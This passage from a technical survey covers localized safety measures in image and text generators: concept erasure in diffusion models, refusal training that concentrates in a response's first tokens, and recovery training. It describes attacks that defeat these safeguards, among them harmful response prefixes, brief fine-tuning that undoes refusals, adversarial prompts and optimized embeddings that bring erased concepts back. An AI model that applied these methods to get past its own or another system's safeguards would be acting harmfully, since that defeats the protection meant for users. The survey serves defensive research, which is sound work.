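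The method still starts with a search for layers. Cywiński and Deja bypassed each cross-attention block in turn to find which ones most affected style and objects. Bypassing one block removed the style almost completely, so they trained an autoencoder on it. They trained a second autoencoder on the block whose bypass damaged objects the most, though the objects remained visible.

To find the features for a concept, they compared pictures with and without it. At each step $t$, feature $i$ gets the score

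$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(\text{with})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{with})} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{without})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{without})}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation at that step. Suppose one feature averages 3 out of a total of 60 in Van Gogh pictures and 0.1 out of 50 in others. Its score is 0.05 − 0.002 = 0.048. A feature that averages 6 out of 60 and 5 out of 50 is more active in both, but it scores 0 because it doesn't distinguish Van Gogh from anything else. For styles, the cutoff leaves one feature at each step. For objects, it leaves 1.9 on average.

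During generation, the method reads the chosen features at every step and every image position. Where a feature's activation $f$ exceeds its overall average, the method replaces it with $\gamma\,\mu_i(\text{with})\,f$, where $\gamma$ is negative. For example, if $\gamma = -1$, $\mu_i(\text{with}) = 0.8$ and $f = 2$, the new value is −1.6. This pushes the picture away from the concept rather than just deleting the feature. The method leaves the other features unchanged and adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. It slows generation by about 10 percent.

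Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects. A classifier checks whether the target style or object has disappeared and whether the others remain. Lee and colleagues used the same benchmark, so SAeUron can be roughly compared with HiRM, Diff-QuickFix and the fine-tuning method ESD.

| Method | What it changes | Styles erased | Other styles kept | Objects erased | Other objects kept |
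|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Weights of the denoising network | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| Diff-QuickFix | One matrix in the first text block | 96.4% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| HiRM, meaningful targets | All of the first text block | 96.2% | 92.7% | 96.2% | 97.8% |
| SAeUron | One or a few features in one U-Net block | 96.8% | 98.7% | 84.2% | 90.1% |

SAeUron preserved other styles best, but when the target was an object, both text-encoder edits erased more and preserved more. Erasing an object with SAeUron also damaged the picture's style, which the classifier recognized only 76.8 percent of the time. The reason may be that SAeUron erases objects by editing only the "object block". In the search for blocks, objects survived when this block was bypassed, so other layers must help to draw them. To erase objects from that block alone, the team needed $\gamma$ values as strong as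 −30, which are likely to disturb other content.

The training and test prompts differed, but the autoencoder's training data included every style it was later used to erase. When Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on only half of the styles, it erased 99.8 percent of those and 51.0 percent of the rest. An operator who needs to block something new may have to train a new autoencoder first.

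SAeUron also transferred poorly to diffusion transformers when Xue and colleagues adapted it to compare with their own method. On Flux.1, with ten images generated per I2P prompt, the share of unsafe images fell from 24.7 to 21.0 percent, but the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image rose from 54.0 to 57.3 percent. Before training an autoencoder, Xue and colleagues' method scores possible locations for it: the text encoder, the blocks that mix text with image tokens, and the later blocks that are closer to texture and layout. Their method reduced the share of unsafe images to 11.5 percent and the share of prompts with at least one to 38.0 percent.

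Other teams have tried to make the features cleaner. *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds supervision to the autoencoder's training, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) trains the autoencoder to represent different concepts with different patterns of active features.

### Steering the output of cross-attention

Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, compute a direction for the concept they want to remove instead of training an autoencoder. They run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a picture of a man" with and without "baroque style". For each cross-attention layer and denoising step, they average the outputs separately for prompts with and without the concept, then subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector $s$ for that layer and step. They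 used 50 pairs for a character such as Snoopy and 210 for nudity.

During generation, CASteer changes the output $c$ at each image position to

$$c' = c - \beta\,\max(\langle s, c\rangle,\, 0)\; s$$

The product $\langle s, c\rangle$ measures how much of the concept is present at that position. Suppose the output has only two numbers, $s = (1, 0)$ and $c = (3, 4)$. The amount is 3, and with the usual $\beta$ of 2 the output becomes $(-3, 4)$. The second number and the overall length of 5 are unchanged. If $c$ were $(-3, 4)$, the amount would be negative and the method would do nothing. CASteer acts in every cross-attention layer at every step, so its edits are local because of the direction $s$ and the check for a negative amount at each position.

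NudeNet detections on I2P fell from 646 to 7, while the CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 31.34 to 31.09. The method was less effective when a single averaged vector covered all seven categories of harm. In that setting, the share of inappropriate images fell from 48.9 to 25.6 percent, and Safe Latent Diffusion did better on hate (22.5 percent against 29.0).

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RASteer*, repeated the nudity test and counted 24 detections for CASteer and 372 for SAeUron, while Gaintseva and colleagues had counted 7 and 18. A stricter detector can't explain the gap for SAeUron, because the two teams nearly agree on ESD-u (113 and 121) and MACE (100 and 109). They may have used different autoencoders or settings. SAeUron's effect on nudity therefore remains uncertain, but CASteer's is large by either count.

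### What each kind of edit leaves intact

Editing even a single layer's weights can change the outputs for harmless prompts, because every prompt passes through that layer. HiRM is designed to keep this change small, and the table above shows that it does so better for objects than for styles.

Changing one attention head leaves the other heads in its layer intact, but the changed head may also carry harmless concepts. The effect of choosing particular heads is hard to isolate because methods tend to combine this choice with others. For example, *What Concepts Lie Within?* also selects risky tokens, and Spectral Nullification selects components inside the heads. In 2024, Basu and colleagues worked at a similar scale by switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons, the individual numbers that carry a prompt's keys and values, in the layers they had identified. This removed artists' styles,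 but switching off more neurons lowered image quality. The team suggests that the same neurons also carry other visual attributes.

Suppressing a feature or a direction leaves the rest of the layer's output intact at that point. In the CASteer example, anything at right angles to $s$ is unchanged. But the directions for similar concepts are rarely at right angles to each other. Wu and colleagues found that with CASteer's direction for Sonic, the check for the concept wrongly fired on 65 percent of the activations for Snoopy, and Snoopy turned into an ordinary dog.

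Their method, RASteer, also computes directions for concepts that should be kept and removes part of their overlap from the direction to be erased. Suppose the direction to erase is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the one to protect is $(0, 1)$. The overlap is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. RASteer reduces the second number by 64 percent ($1 - 0.36 = 0.64$), leaving $(0.8, 0.216)$, and scales the result back to length 1. It keeps some of the overlap because removing all of it can weaken the erasure. When RASteer erased Snoopy, the FID between its Mickey Mouse pictures and the original model's was 82, compared with 180 for CASteer. Snoopy was recognizable in 10.8 percent of pictures, compared with 25.4 percent without the correction.

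Wu and colleagues also tested whether steering every cross-attention layer is necessary. They divided the layers into Low, Middle and High groups. Steering only the Low and Middle groups erased Snoopy and Van Gogh's style as well as steering all the layers did, and changed the retained concepts less. FID for the retained concepts was 61.7 instead of 70.8 after erasing Snoopy, and 83.9 instead of 86.5 after erasing Van Gogh. Wu and colleagues still steer every layer by default, so that an operator doesn't have to select layers again for each architecture.

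## Do the same ideas work for tokens in text and in autoregressive image models?

Most chatbots and some image generators are autoregressive: they produce one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt $c$ and on all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}, c)$$

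An autoregressive model can't change a token once it has generated it, so an early token constrains everything after it, much as an early denoising step fixes the layout of a picture. Li and colleagues illustrate the text version of the noising test with a model that writes stories about cats or dogs. If someone cuts off the last few words of a cat story, the model will probably still finish it as one, but if the cut comes before the first mention of the cat, the new version may be about a dog.

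A critical window in text can be only a few tokens long. In a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude suddenly switched from writing code to looking at pictures of Yellowstone. Li and colleagues model such switches as two kinds of output that look the same up to some token and almost never overlap a few tokens later. When a user asks a chatbot for something harmful, the critical tokens come at the start of the response, because a safe response nearly always opens with a refusal.

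### Safety training in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the chat models of the time depended on those opening words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of its responses to 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers started the responses of the base model, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. The same words lowered the share from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for the base version of Gemma-7B.

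Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained and base models along the text of harmful responses. The models' predictions differed strongly at the first few tokens and much less after that, which suggests that safety training had mostly changed how responses begin. A model trained this way is therefore likely to continue a harmful response once one has begun.

Qi and colleagues think safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response because of the data it uses. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself writes, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

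Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. When a model trains on a token to which it already gives probability $p$, the size of the gradient on that token's score is proportional to $1 - p$. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, this factor is 0.95. Later in the refusal, the base model can often predict the next word, and at a probability of 0.98 the factor is only 0.02. Their proof assumes that later tokens are nearly certain, but the average probability they measured levelled off at around 0.5. The average gradient is still about half the maximum there, so this can explain only part of the concentration.

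The same concentration makes safety training easy to undo. After six training updates on harmful examples, the share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses that were harmful rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. Qi and colleagues largely prevented this by penalizing changes to the model's predictions, with a much higher penalty for the first five tokens than for the rest. After full training on the harmful examples, 4.6 percent of responses were harmful with the penalty, compared with 88.9 percent without it. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects tokens by vocabulary instead of position. The method finds the words whose probabilities differ most between a safety-trained model and its base version, and constrains only those words during later training.

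### Training on recoveries

The remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed follows from splitting the probability of a harmful response $h$ into two factors:

$$p(h \mid c) = p(h_1 \mid c)\; p(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid c, h_1)$$

Safety training can make the product very small by shrinking only the first factor. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the harmful response has a probability of 0.0009, but a response that begins with $h_1$ will still continue harmfully 90 percent of the time.

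They therefore wrote 256 training examples that shrink the second factor too. Half of the responses are ordinary refusals, and the other half start with between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer, then switch to a refusal. They mixed these examples with harmless instructions and the model's own earlier answers to keep its ordinary behaviour the same.

Recovery training reduced the attack success rate from 57.0 to 4.5 percent when a response began with 40 tokens of harmful text. The rate fell from 65.6 to 19.0 percent for adversarial suffixes found by automated search, and from 84.3 to 1.0 percent for attacks that vary the sampling settings. General helpfulness declined slightly, with the model's win rate against a reference model dropping from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. A possible explanation from Li and colleagues' theory is that, after recovery training, a harmful opening can also be the start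 of a safe response, so the opening no longer determines whether the full response is harmful.

### Protecting later positions

Recovery training works less well when the harmful start of a response is longer than those in the training examples. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma 2 model with this training on responses that began with 500 tokens of harmful text. It refused to continue in 47 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the set of prompts. The same model without recovery training almost never refused.

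Their own method checks the response during generation without changing the model's weights. In chat models, a special marker opens the assistant's turn, and safety training teaches the model to refuse right after it. Every 100 tokens or so, the method copies the unfinished response, adds the marker to the copy and has the model generate up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, generation stops. Otherwise, the method discards the copy and the original response continues.

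A second version skips the extra writing and applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the inserted marker. On held-out conversations, it was more than 99.5 percent accurate, much better than a classifier applied at the last ordinary token. It stopped nearly all harmful responses at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, with almost no false alarms on ordinary tasks.

The checks became more accurate as the response got longer, as they do for images late in denoising. Stopping a response takes effect at once, unlike a late correction to an image. The operator still has to withhold new text until it has been checked, or the user may see up to 100 harmful tokens before the first alarm.

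Other teams have changed how the model is trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains it in stages. Compared with ordinary preference training, this roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens and raised average suppression between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, so the effect extended well past the opening. Lyu and colleagues found that a response can turn harmful even after a long refusal, so they train the model to recover at positions throughout the response. For each example, they try several places where the response might turn harmful and train on the worst one.

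Some work still intervenes at the start of the response. *First Token Matters* (2026) adds one learned token there in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The token made models that already had safety training less harmful, lowering the harmfulness score on one set of adversarial prompts from 17.6 to 13.2. A token trained the same way but placed before the user's prompt was much less effective.

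*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The effect of training then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision. The paper argues that this removes the single point of attack, but it also reports that overwriting the decision makes replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. The decision is therefore still a critical token, though it is based on more information than the first word of a refusal.

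### Language models that fill positions in any order

Diffusion language models don't have to generate text in reading order, so the last word of a response can appear before the first. In the most common kind, which includes the openly available models LLaDA and Dream, the response starts as a row of blanks, called masks. At each denoising step, the model predicts a token for every blank and makes some of its predictions final.

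A safeguard for a diffusion language model can target both a denoising step and a token position. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined the two separately in *Beyond Token Positions*. They placed a refusal in the blank response of the base LLaDA model before denoising began and varied only its position. Without the refusal, 86.3 percent of responses to harmful prompts were unsafe. This fell to 7.7 percent with a refusal at the start and 41.9 percent with one three quarters of the way through. In the safety-trained LLaDA, a compliant phrase raised the unsafe share from 1.3 percent to 93.9 percent when placed at the start and 29.7 percent when placed near the end. Tokens fixed early in denoising therefore affect safety wherever they are in the response, but their effect is largest at the beginning.

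Wang and colleagues also fixed a single refusal word at different steps. This helped most in the first few steps and made little difference after about step 16. The decline may look steeper than it is, because they intervened only if the model was already predicting a refusal word at that step. Fewer responses may have met this condition at later steps, and the others would have continued unchanged.

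In LLaDA, 98 percent of the unsafe responses had a refusal word as the top prediction at some point, but the model fixed one in the text in only 4.1 percent of cases. This signal lasted 7 steps on average in unsafe responses and 21 in safe ones. Wang and colleagues therefore fix a refusal word as soon as the signal has stayed strong for three steps. On adversarial prompts based on the HarmBench test set, this cut unsafe responses from 26.5 to 12.8 percent for Dream and from 40.5 to 34.0 percent for LLaDA. Accuracy on school mathematics and news classification hardly changed, but neither task tests whether the method makes the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

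Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, had reached a different conclusion about position. In their tests on LLaDA, phrases that encouraged compliance did more harm in the middle of the response than at the start, so they train the model to produce refusals between tokens 20 and 60. But they used different phrases in the two places, such as "Sure" at the start and "The next step is" in the middle. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase everywhere, so their test isolates position better. Xie and colleagues also found that LLaDA fills its blanks roughly from left to right, so step and position are more closely linked in practice than the model's design requires.

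The theory of critical windows suggests that a safeguard for masked models has to act early. Li and colleagues consider a model that can write only two texts and reveals their tokens in random order. Suppose that the texts differ at 20 positions. Once the model reveals any of these, the text is determined. After the model has revealed a tenth of all positions, the chance that none of the 20 is among them is $0.9^{20}$, or 12 percent. If the texts differ at only one position, the chance that it is still hidden is 90 percent, and the outcome may remain undecided until the last step.

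Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, show that the window can also be narrower in masked models than in uniform diffusion models, which start from random tokens instead of blanks and can change any token at any step. For a text of $d$ tokens, the window's width shrinks like $1/d$ in masked models and like $1/\sqrt{d}$ in uniform ones, ignoring logarithmic factors. Making the text 100 times longer therefore makes the window about 100 times narrower in masked models and 10 times narrower in uniform ones. The proof concerns an artificial collection of random texts, so it doesn't give step numbers for real responses. Masked models also can't normally revise a token once it is revealed, so if a safeguard misses the window, later steps can't correct the tokens revealed during it.

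### SADDER: correcting only the risky positions

In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of a mask to text. Their method, SADDER, builds on an earlier method, SAD, which steers every open position away from a collection of unsafe texts. SADDER first selects which positions to steer.

To prepare, the team runs the model on pairs of harmful and safe responses to the same prompts and records its internal state at one layer. The average over harmful responses is $\bar h_{\text{harm}}$ and the average over safe ones is $\bar h_{\text{safe}}$. As in CASteer, the unsafe direction $v$ is the difference between the two averages (harmful minus safe), scaled to length 1. The midpoint between them is $m$. At each denoising step in an early window, SADDER then does the following:

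1. It scores each open position $l$ by how far its state $h_l$ lies beyond the midpoint in the unsafe direction: $s_l = \langle h_l - m,\, v\rangle$.
2. It sets a gate $a_l$ to 1 if the score is above zero, which means that the state is closer to the harmful average, and to 0 otherwise.
3. It corrects the predicted probabilities only where the gate is 1:

$$\tilde p_l = p_l + \eta\,\beta\, a_l\,(p_l - u_l)$$

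Here $p_l$ is the model's prediction and $u_l$ is the prediction implied by the unsafe texts, weighted toward those that resemble the current draft. The factor $\beta$ grows as the draft becomes more similar to the unsafe texts, and the operator sets the strength $\eta$.

Suppose the state has only two numbers, with a harmful average of $(3, 1)$ and a safe average of $(1, 1)$. The midpoint is $(2, 1)$ and $v$ is $(1, 0)$. A position with state $(2.5, 4)$ scores 0.5, so SADDER corrects it, but it leaves a position with state $(1.2, 0)$ unchanged because the score is −0.8. Suppose an abusive word at the first position has a probability of 0.30 under the model and 0.50 in the unsafe texts. If $\eta\beta$ is 0.5, the word's probability drops to 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.50) = 0.20, and words that are less likely in the unsafe texts than under the model become more likely.

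The main comparison used the base LLaDA model with 600 unsafe prompts from each of two collections. It also included a version with a warm-up, which corrects every position for the first 8 of 32 steps and only selected positions for the next 8. Perplexity measures how badly another language model predicts the text, so lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

| Method | Unsafe, RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity, unsafe / harmless prompts | Unsafe, BeaverTails | Perplexity, unsafe / harmless prompts |
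|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 38.6% | 21.1 / 17.5 | 38.6% | 20.6 / 17.5 |
| SAD, every open position | 32.4% | 29.3 / 30.0 | 27.1% | 35.1 / 47.1 |
| SADDER, selected positions | 29.4% | 42.1 / 18.4 | 29.9% | 34.6 / 27.8 |
| SADDER with warm-up | 31.2% | 31.6 / 44.3 | 24.4% | 36.9 / 44.1 |
| Best of eight | 19.0% | 20.5 / 19.5 | 18.6% | 24.2 / 19.5 |

Limiting the intervention to selected positions clearly protected harmless text, as a mask protects the rest of a picture, but its effect on safety was mixed. SADDER left fewer unsafe responses than SAD on one collection and more on the other. With Dream, SAD was safer on both. SADDER also made responses to unsafe prompts in the first collection less fluent than SAD did. Generating eight responses and keeping the best gave the safest text, but took eight times as many network runs.

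These comparisons used settings chosen separately for each method, so they mix the effect of selection with differences in strength. Yusuf and colleagues ran a cleaner test, comparing both methods over the same range of strengths on two uniform diffusion models, Duo and UDLM. On Duo, SAD was safer at every strength, with 41.1 percent of responses unsafe at the highest strength compared with 43.6 percent for SADDER, but SADDER kept harmless text closer to the reference. At the same text quality, however, SAD left 43.4 percent of responses unsafe and SADDER left 45.0 percent, so weakening SAD worked better than selecting positions. On UDLM, SADDER's best result was slightly safer than SAD's (45.9 percent unsafe against 47.4 percent), and its text was better.

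### Image generators that work token by token

Autoregressive image generators represent an image as a grid of visual tokens from a fixed vocabulary. They typically generate the grid row by row, and a decoder then turns it into pixels. In *OBLIVIATE*, Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) argue that harm in these images builds up over the sequence instead of appearing at one token. Their method, Obliviate, therefore trains on every token of a generated sequence at once, an approach that had already helped with concept erasure in diffusion models.

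Obliviate applies ESD's training rule to next-token predictions. With $z$ for the scores that the original model gives to possible next tokens, the target at position $k$ is

$$z_{\text{target}} = z(x_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,[z(x_{<k}, c) - z(x_{<k}, \varnothing)]$$

where $c$ is the unwanted concept, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $x_{<k}$ is the picture so far. Both predictions must continue the same unfinished picture. An earlier method, EAR, generated one picture with the concept and another without it, so the difference between its predictions also reflected everything else in which the two pictures differed.

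Suppose only two visual tokens are possible and the second always scores 0. In a region where the concept is forming, the first scores 2 with the prompt and 1 without it. At $\eta = 2$ the target score is 1 − 2 × (2 − 1) = −1, which lowers the first token's probability from 88 to 27 percent. In a patch of sky, the first token might score 0.5 with or without the prompt, so the target is also 0.5 and training changes nothing. Obliviate therefore selects positions in a soft way, because it trains on all of them but changes scores most where the concept affects them most.

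The table shows how often a classifier found nudity in pictures from Janus-Pro, one of the three models tested. EAR trains on separate windows of tokens, and SLD is Safe Latent Diffusion adapted to visual tokens.

| Method | T2I-RiskyPrompt | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 62.1% | 14.4% | 55.8% | 18.7% | 12.39 |
| Negative prompt | 18.5% | 10.7% | 19.0% | 6.0% | 13.74 |
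| SLD, adapted | 50.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% | 5.7% | 18.32 |
| EAR | 28.3% | 6.0% | 11.6% | 0.8% | 31.63 |
| Obliviate | 18.1% | 5.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 12.31 |

Obliviate removed about as much nudity as EAR or more, without EAR's loss of quality. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of whole sequences, because the two methods also differ in how they pair the predictions and in what they train the model to match. Shakibania and colleagues compared whole sequences with single tokens directly, in the model Liquid. Training on single tokens had erased nothing after 40 updates, while training on whole sequences showed results within 20. But an update on a whole sequence contains one training signal for each token, and a picture can have thousands of tokens. The test therefore shows that training on whole sequences is far more efficient, but showing that harm is spread out would have required giving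 both versions the same number of signals.

Results for other content fit the idea better. Obliviate lowered detection of the Coca-Cola logo in Liquid from 94.6 to 5.2 percent. Detection of gore fell less, from 87.7 to 39.1 percent in Liquid and from 94.7 to 77.8 percent in Janus-Pro. A logo has a fixed design in a small area, while blood can appear in many forms across a scene. Likewise, the exact name was the best target description for the logo, while a longer list of related terms worked better for nudity.

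### When the meaning is spread over a sentence

Selecting a few tokens works well for refusals because a refusal has a recognizable opening that determines the rest of the response. Abusive words are also fairly easy to locate, but other harmful text consists of ordinary words that are harmful only in combination.

Yusuf and colleagues work out when corrections at separate positions together produce a safe text. Their formula is exact at one position if the correction strength equals the odds that the position is unsafe, but SADDER can only approximate those odds. For the corrections to be consistent with one safe distribution over whole texts, the choice of word at each position must also be uncorrelated with whether the rest of the text is safe, and in real sentences the two are often correlated.

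Correcting each position separately can also fail when a model generates several tokens in parallel. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "shoot the film", "shoot the neighbours", "watch the film" and "watch the neighbours", and only "shoot the neighbours" is unsafe. "Shoot" and "neighbours" each appear in one of the three safe phrases, so a perfect correction at each position gives each word a probability of one third. If the model chooses both words in the same step, it still writes "shoot the neighbours" one time in nine, compared with one in four without a safeguard. If it chooses "shoot" first and then predicts the last word from that choice, a perfect safeguard can rule out "neighbours".

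A safeguard for this kind of text therefore has to read the whole draft, even if it changes only one word. Autoregressive models allow this at every token. A diffusion language model allows this only if it fills in dependent words at different steps, which slows generation and loses some of the speed that makes such models attractive.

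## How well do local interventions resist attack, and what do they damage?

Most tests described so far count how often a guarded model produces harmful content from a fixed set of prompts. A low count can mean that the model has lost the ability to produce it, or only that those prompts no longer trigger it, in which case other inputs may bring the content back.

### Avoiding a concept and removing it

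*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes removal, which makes a concept unlikely to appear whatever the input, from avoidance, which only changes how the model responds to the prompt. A model that avoids churches draws something else when prompted for one, but it may still complete a half-finished picture of a church.

The team erased ten kinds of object and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and then tried to bring each one back with several probes:

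- They searched for an input embedding that makes the edited model produce the concept.
- They ran UnlearnDiffAtk, an existing attack that searches for adversarial prompts.
- They ran the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and had the edited model finish the picture.
- They cut a square out of a picture of the concept and had the edited model fill it in.
- They added extra noise at every step, made 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one closest to the concept.

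The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept, so lower is safer. In the last row, which covers concepts that the edit should have left alone, higher is better. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, while ESD-u changes the wider network. RECE repeats UCE's closed-form edit against embeddings that still produce the concept. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and fine-tunes the model against them. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at drawing the concept.

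| Probe | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 3.6% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Optimized embedding | 65.9% | 31.8% | 58.2% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial prompt | 21.0% | 16.6% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Completion after 5 steps | 37.8% | 32.5% | 36.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Completion after 10 steps | 54.8% | 36.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Inpainting | 69.1% | 68.5% | 68.2% | 63.8% | 61.7% |
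| Added noise | 30.7% | 27.7% | 13.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Other concepts | 71.3% | 70.4% | 71.7% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

All five methods seem to work with ordinary prompts, but they perform differently under the other probes, and no single probe is enough to evaluate them. RECE resists adversarial prompts well, but the concept returns in more than half of the pictures when the attacker searches over embeddings. STEREO resists both attacks, but a fifth of its pictures still show the concept if the original model has run the first ten denoising steps.

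Gradient ascent and STEREO, the two most resistant methods, also did the most damage. They scored roughly 25 points below the unedited model on concepts that they should have preserved. The unedited model scores about 78 percent on the same classifier.

The inpainting test is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because the classifier saw the whole picture and the missing square covered only about 19 percent of it. The classifier could often identify the object from the visible part alone, which explains why all the methods score above 60 percent. CLIP scores for the filled square alone show a clearer difference: 29.5 for the original model, 26.8 for ESD-x and 23.9 for ESD-u.

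Repeated attempts raise the noise probe's scores. If a model showed the concept in 1 percent of its pictures, the best of 24 independent attempts would show it 21 percent of the time. The scores for added noise therefore don't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of repeated attempts.

### Limiting an edit to some layers

ESD-x and ESD-u use the same training rule, and Lu and colleagues trained both for 200 updates, so they are a natural comparison between a narrow edit (ESD-x) and a wider one (ESD-u). The wider edit was much harder to undo with two of the attacks. An optimized embedding brought the concept back in 65.9 percent of pictures with ESD-x and 31.8 percent with ESD-u. When the edited model finished a picture after the original model had run the first ten steps, the rates were 54.8 and 36.9 percent. These gaps are large relative to the standard deviations, which are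 between 2.7 and 3.6 points. The gaps were much smaller for adversarial prompts and added noise.

This result fits the role of cross-attention. ESD-x changes how the text influences the image, so the concept's name no longer has its old effect. The rest of the network can still generate the concept if a different embedding or a partly denoised image steers it that way.

The two versions scored almost the same (71.3 and 70.4 percent) on the concepts that the edits should have preserved. This suggests that the narrow edit gained nothing in return. But these concepts have little in common with each other.

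Shi and colleagues compared the same two methods on a harder case, in which the celebrity to be erased appears with another who should stay. For three targets, the second celebrity was recognizable in 61.3, 57.3 and 46.0 percent of pictures with ESD-x, but only 22.7, 39.3 and 14.7 percent with ESD-u. One target remained recognizable in 26.7 percent of pictures with ESD-x, compared with 0.7 percent with ESD-u. Limiting ESD to cross-attention therefore seems to protect closely related content but make the erasure easier to reverse.

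ESD-x and ESD-u differ in how many weights they change as well as in which layers, so either difference could explain the results. Both act at every image position and denoising step, so comparing them can't show whether a mask or a time limit weakens a safeguard. Both also change the weights, so the results don't apply to methods that act only during sampling. Lu and colleagues didn't test nudity or violence.

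Other experiments show that a narrow edit can resist attack if developers train it to. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents S-GRACE, which changes only the text encoder. The method alternates between searching for embeddings that bring the concept back and training the encoder against them. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack's success rate for nudity was 12.7 percent against S-GRACE and 80.0 percent against ESD.

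S-GRACE did less well on violence (37.6 percent) and illegal activity (73.5 percent). Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that it remains vulnerable to an existing attack that optimizes embeddings, the kind of search that revealed ESD-x's weakness.

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make an even narrower edit by locating and updating the neurons associated with a concept. They report that erased concepts returned less often than with competing methods under five attacks, including one of their own that exploits the initial latent. How developers choose and train the edited parts may therefore matter as much as the share of the network they edit.

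### Attacks on sampling-only safeguards

A method that doesn't change the model's weights can achieve only avoidance, because the model is still able to produce the concept. Avoidance may still be enough for an online service, where users can't switch the safeguard off.

Random disturbances rarely got past Example-Based Spatial Guidance (EBSG), Kil and colleagues' method for intervening only in particular image regions and denoising steps. They repeated the noise probe with EBSG running throughout, made 24 pictures for each of 79 adversarial prompts, and selected one per prompt in three ways, including by the highest nudity score. With each selection method, only one of the 79 selected pictures was a full violation.

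A deliberate disturbance can be much more effective. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) audits models by adding a small push at each denoising step and searching for the least total push that makes the concept appear. The model with inference-time guidance had been rated safe in tests with prompts, but the required push was close to zero and the measured leak was 85.5 percent.

These results are compatible because random noise is a much weaker test than an optimized perturbation, and the two tests apply to different situations. Someone who can adjust every denoising step can usually also turn off the safeguard, so the audit mostly shows what the model can still do. The noise probe gives better evidence about a service that controls its own sampling, though it covers only one kind of disturbance.

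### How each kind of locality can fail

Each limit on where or when a safeguard acts creates its own weakness.

- The mask can miss the unsafe region. When Kil and colleagues removed EBSG's image probe, leaving only keywords to find the region, the safety rate fell from 88.3 to 71.7 percent on violence and from 58.3 to 35.0 percent on self-harm.
- The trigger can come too late. The completion probe measures this indirectly, since handing the picture over after ten steps is like switching the edit on after ten steps. With ESD-x, the concept appeared in 3.6 percent of pictures when the edit ran from the start and in 54.8 percent when it began after ten steps. With gradient ascent, the rate rose only from 0.6 to 3.2 percent, so a late start is much less harmful if the edit is strong.
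- An untreated layer can still supply the concept. Causal tracing found that many U-Net layers can restore a concept, so an edit to a few of them may leave other routes open. Editing the text side avoids that problem, but *TEA* (2026) warns that methods which change prompt embeddings during sampling remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts.
- Users can remove a sampling-only safeguard if the weights are public. Edited weights have no such switch, but further fine-tuning may bring the concept back. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that research on concept erasure has paid limited attention to this risk.

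### Damage to related concepts

Even a well-placed mask can damage concepts similar to the erased one. Shi and colleagues call this the neighbour gap, and they designed Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure (NLCE) to reduce it.

NLCE first looks for neighbours of the target among Wikipedia titles. It keeps those with similar embeddings, discards rare and abstract terms, and ranks the rest by how much their pictures resemble the target's. It then changes the cross-attention weights with the matrix

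$$P = I - \beta P_{\text{target}} + \gamma P_{\text{near}} P_{\text{target}}$$

Here $P_{\text{target}}$ extracts the part of an embedding that lies along the target's main directions, and $P_{\text{near}}$ does the same for the neighbours. The second term removes the target's part, and the third restores what the neighbours share with the target.

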